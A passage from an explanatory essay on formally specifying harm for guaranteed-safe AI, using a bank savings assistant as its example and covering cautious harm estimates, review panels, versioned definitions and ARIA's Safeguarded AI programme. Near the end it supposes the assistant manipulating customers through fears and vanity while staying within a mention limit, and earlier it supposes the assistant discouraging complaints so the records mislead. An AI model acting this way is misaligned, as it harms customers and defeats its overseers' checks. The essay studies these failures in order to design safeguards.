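The probability-weighted average is about 10%. The method in the paper instead uses a number α between 0 and 1, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the running total up to and including that theory. With α at 0.1, the software keeps the first three theories and its estimate is 30%. If the bank blocks messages with more than a 20% chance of harm, it would send this message if it used the average but block it if it used the cautious estimate.

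The guarantee is:

```
With probability at least  1 − α / (starting probability of the true theory),
at every step:   true chance of harm  ≤  highest chance given by any theory kept
```

Each theory started at 0.25, so with α at 0.1 the guarantee holds with probability at least 60%. Lowering α to 0.04 raises this to 84%, but the software then also keeps the fourth theory, and its estimate rises to 90%. The bank has to trade confidence in the estimate against the number of messages it can send.

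Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple gambling game in which a program chose among ten options and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The program rejected almost every option when α was close to 0, and rejected few but often caused explosions when α was close to 1. At values in between, it did about as well as a program that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list preventing overcaution as an open problem.

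The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. In the game it always was, because the program started with every possible reward rule, but nobody can list every possible theory of harm. None of the four theories in the table would have counted the sales firm's rehearsals of its pitch on a simulated customer as harm. If the panel would count them, the true theory had a starting probability of zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. When no candidate is true, independent data raise the probability of whichever candidates come closest to predicting the observations, and those can be badly wrong about a new kind of case.

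A deeper problem is that open texture may leave no true chance of harm for the estimate to exceed. This happens if neither the way people use the word "harm" nor the facts determine whether the rehearsals were harmful. The bank could define the right answer as whatever the panel would rule. But the panel may have no view until it considers the case, so the bank can't infer one from the panel's past labels.

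Even if the true theory is on the list, it may be impossible to identify. One theory might say that a message is harmful when it harms a customer, and another that it is harmful when someone records a complaint. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data. If the assistant starts discouraging complaints, the data will favour the wrong theory, the one about records. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list while the records remain accurate. If the true theory also counts interfering with the records as harm, a cautious system can then avoid the first act of interference. This wouldn't help if the complaint form had never let customers report dread, because the records would have left out that harm from the start.

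### Sending unsettled cases to a panel

The bank can also admit that its definition has gaps and say who will fill them. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every contingency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such contracts to reward functions, the formulas whose values AI systems learn to maximise. They argue that designers unavoidably misspecify these formulas, just as people who write contracts leave things out. Contracts between people still work, partly because outside institutions and shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can draw on such institutions and norms as people do.

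*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. It argues that a complete contract is infeasible partly because there are too many possible outputs to specify a reward for each. But a short rule can cover any number of outputs, so Hart's indeterminacy of aim is a stronger reason.

A contractor who finds a gap can ask the client or guess what a court would say. Software will do neither unless somebody builds it to. The simplest version is for the assistant to hold any message that its definition doesn't settle and send it to a human panel, whose ruling then binds later cases. Suppose the panel has made two rulings:

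| Mentions of poverty a month | Chosen to suit the customer's fears? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Manipulative |
| 1 | No | Acceptable |

A program can follow these rulings without understanding manipulation. It blocks any pattern of messages that is at least as bad as the first in both respects, such as eight mentions chosen to suit the customer's fears. It allows any pattern that is no worse than the second. Neither rule covers three mentions chosen to suit her fears, so the program refers that case to the panel. If the panel calls it manipulative, the ruling also covers four and five mentions of the same kind. A verifier can prove that the program always follows the rulings and never sends an unsettled message before the panel has decided. It can't prove that the panel is right, and a mistaken ruling would apply to later cases just as a correct one would.

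The program compares cases only on the features it records. If a customer asked for eight blunt reminders a month because she knows she puts things off, the program would block them. A court could treat her request as a relevant difference and make an exception. The bank would need to let customers appeal to the panel, which could then add "the customer asked for it" to the recorded features.

Researchers have proposed using precedents like this for AI more generally. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes a process in which experts, the public and language models collect cases to use alongside written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the main attraction of using cases is that people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle or on what it means.

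The bank's three advisers are only partly an example of this. They could all accept sending the plain table, but they disagreed most about the savings assistant itself. A collection of agreed cases may therefore help least with the cases people most want settled. The panel could still decide those by a vote, and customers would at least know the ruling.

Referral also takes a lot of work. If the assistant sends a million messages a month and refers 1% of them, the panel has 10,000 cases to decide. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten people working full time. Precedents should reduce referrals over time, but a rushed panel may start approving whatever it receives. The panel also never sees cases that the software wrongly treats as settled.

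### Versions and expiry dates

Each ruling may lead the bank to revise its definition. If every version has a number, the bank can state which one a proof refers to. How much work it takes to prove that the assistant satisfies a new version depends on the revision:

| Revision | Effect on the existing proof |
|---|---|
| Removes a prohibition | The proof is still enough, because the system already obeys a stricter rule |
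| Adds a prohibition about something already in the model | The proof still covers the old prohibitions, and the bank has to prove the new one |
| Adds a prohibition about something not in the model | Engineers have to extend the model and check whether the old proof still works |
| Changes a word that several prohibitions use | Engineers have to recheck every part of the proof that depends on the word |

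For example, a bank that has proved that no customer can lose more than £150 needs no new proof if it raises the limit to £400. If it lowers the limit from £400 to £150, it does need one, because the proof for the £400 limit does not rule out a loss of £300.

Better tools could make revision less work. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, describes software that would store models, specifications and proofs together and keep a history of every version. When someone added a fact, the software would recheck only what that fact affected. People would then be less tempted to keep a bad definition just because proofs take so much work. But the software would also make it easier for a company to loosen its own rules.

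A version can also have an expiry date. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper suggests something similar for whole systems, which would run for a fixed period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless engineers had verified them again. The bank's version could expire every January, after which the assistant could send only account balances until the regulator approved a new one. But shutting down could become so inconvenient that the regulator renews the old version without reading the complaints.

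Version numbers also help when a word's ordinary meaning changes. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has broadened in discussions of AI to cover milder problems and new kinds of problem. A customer who reads an old certificate saying that the assistant is "safe" may think the engineers checked for more than they did. If the certificate named the version of the definition they used, she could look up what it covered.

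### What the guaranteed-safety programme now says about social harm

Most of these devices appear in some form in the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. They ranked safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that encodes everything humans might want in every context). A rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets is at level 2, and a hand-written specification of a limited property, such as a ban on false figures, is at level 3. So an argument that no definition of harm can be complete counts against level 7 but not against the levels below it.

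Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original aims were to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through verified "gatekeepers". In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple announced that the programme would no longer pay for specialised AI systems, because he expected ordinary AI development to produce many of the same abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

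Ammann, who now directs the programme, has made cybersecurity its first application. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither she nor Dalrymple attributes the change to the difficulty of defining harm, so it is not evidence that social harm can't be specified. But because of the change, the programme's first results will provide little evidence either way.

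Ammann writes that specifications affecting the public reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and that these choices have to be legitimate to the people affected. The programme has sought researchers in law, economics and the social sciences to work on this. It treats the choice of a definition as a matter for deliberation and bargaining, which seems right for a contested concept. One of her example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a power-grid controller that people could switch off, but not for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

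The critics' case is strongest for systems that talk to people. The reply to critics says that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Yet it also lists an AI system's ability to exploit human psychology among the dangers that make the approach necessary. A commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation, or build a model of human psychology that errs only on the safe side. The reply contains no such specification. It does propose keeping the dangerous system away from people and showing them only verified outputs, which might work for designing a supply chain but not for conversation.

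Other critics doubt the approach even for physical harm. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that no existing DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that nobody can use it to make smallpox, and no drone with a proof that it can't cause harm. Such proofs would be very valuable, so he thinks we would already have some if they were practical. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that relying on a world model and a specification just moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers studied specific threats directly.

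Dickson's argument weakens as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But that success was in software security, which covers only some of the ways a helicopter can harm people. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but moving it can help. The bank's regulator could examine a written condition, such as "no more than half of a customer's savings", more easily than the whole assistant.

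### Limits on force and limits on influence

Whether a partial definition works depends largely on how closely what it measures tracks what people care about. Suppose engineers want a lift's doors never to crush anyone's hand, so they limit the doors' closing force. Doctors and engineers understand how injury depends on force, and that connection doesn't weaken if someone sets the doors to close as fast as possible within the limit. The limit doesn't cover some accidents, such as a scarf caught between the doors, but engineers can add a sensor for those.

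If the bank limits the savings assistant to two mentions of poverty a month but keeps rewarding it for higher transfers, the assistant may learn to send pictures of cold, empty houses, or to praise customers who save more than their neighbours. These messages stay within the limit but still exploit customers' fears and vanity. The number of mentions was a fair measure of manipulation only while the assistant manipulated people by mentioning poverty. A longer list of forbidden topics would have the same weakness, because there are many ways to influence a person and the reward would still favour any that the list left out.

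The bank would do better to limit something closer to the cause, such as the program's use of a customer's past reactions to choose her messages. This resembles the condition on viruses, which is based on how infection happens rather than on which viruses have caused it before. But scientists know far more about how a virus enters a cell than about how a message changes someone's mind.

The bank can also limit the financial effect of manipulation. Suppose the assistant may not raise any customer's monthly transfers by more than £50 in a year. The customer who went from £150 to £400 would have stopped at £200, so she would be putting aside an extra £50 a month instead of £250. She might also have kept her evening class. A verifier could prove from the account records that the assistant kept to the limit, without any definition of manipulation. The messages could still have kept her awake,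 and the bank would need a separate rule for those.
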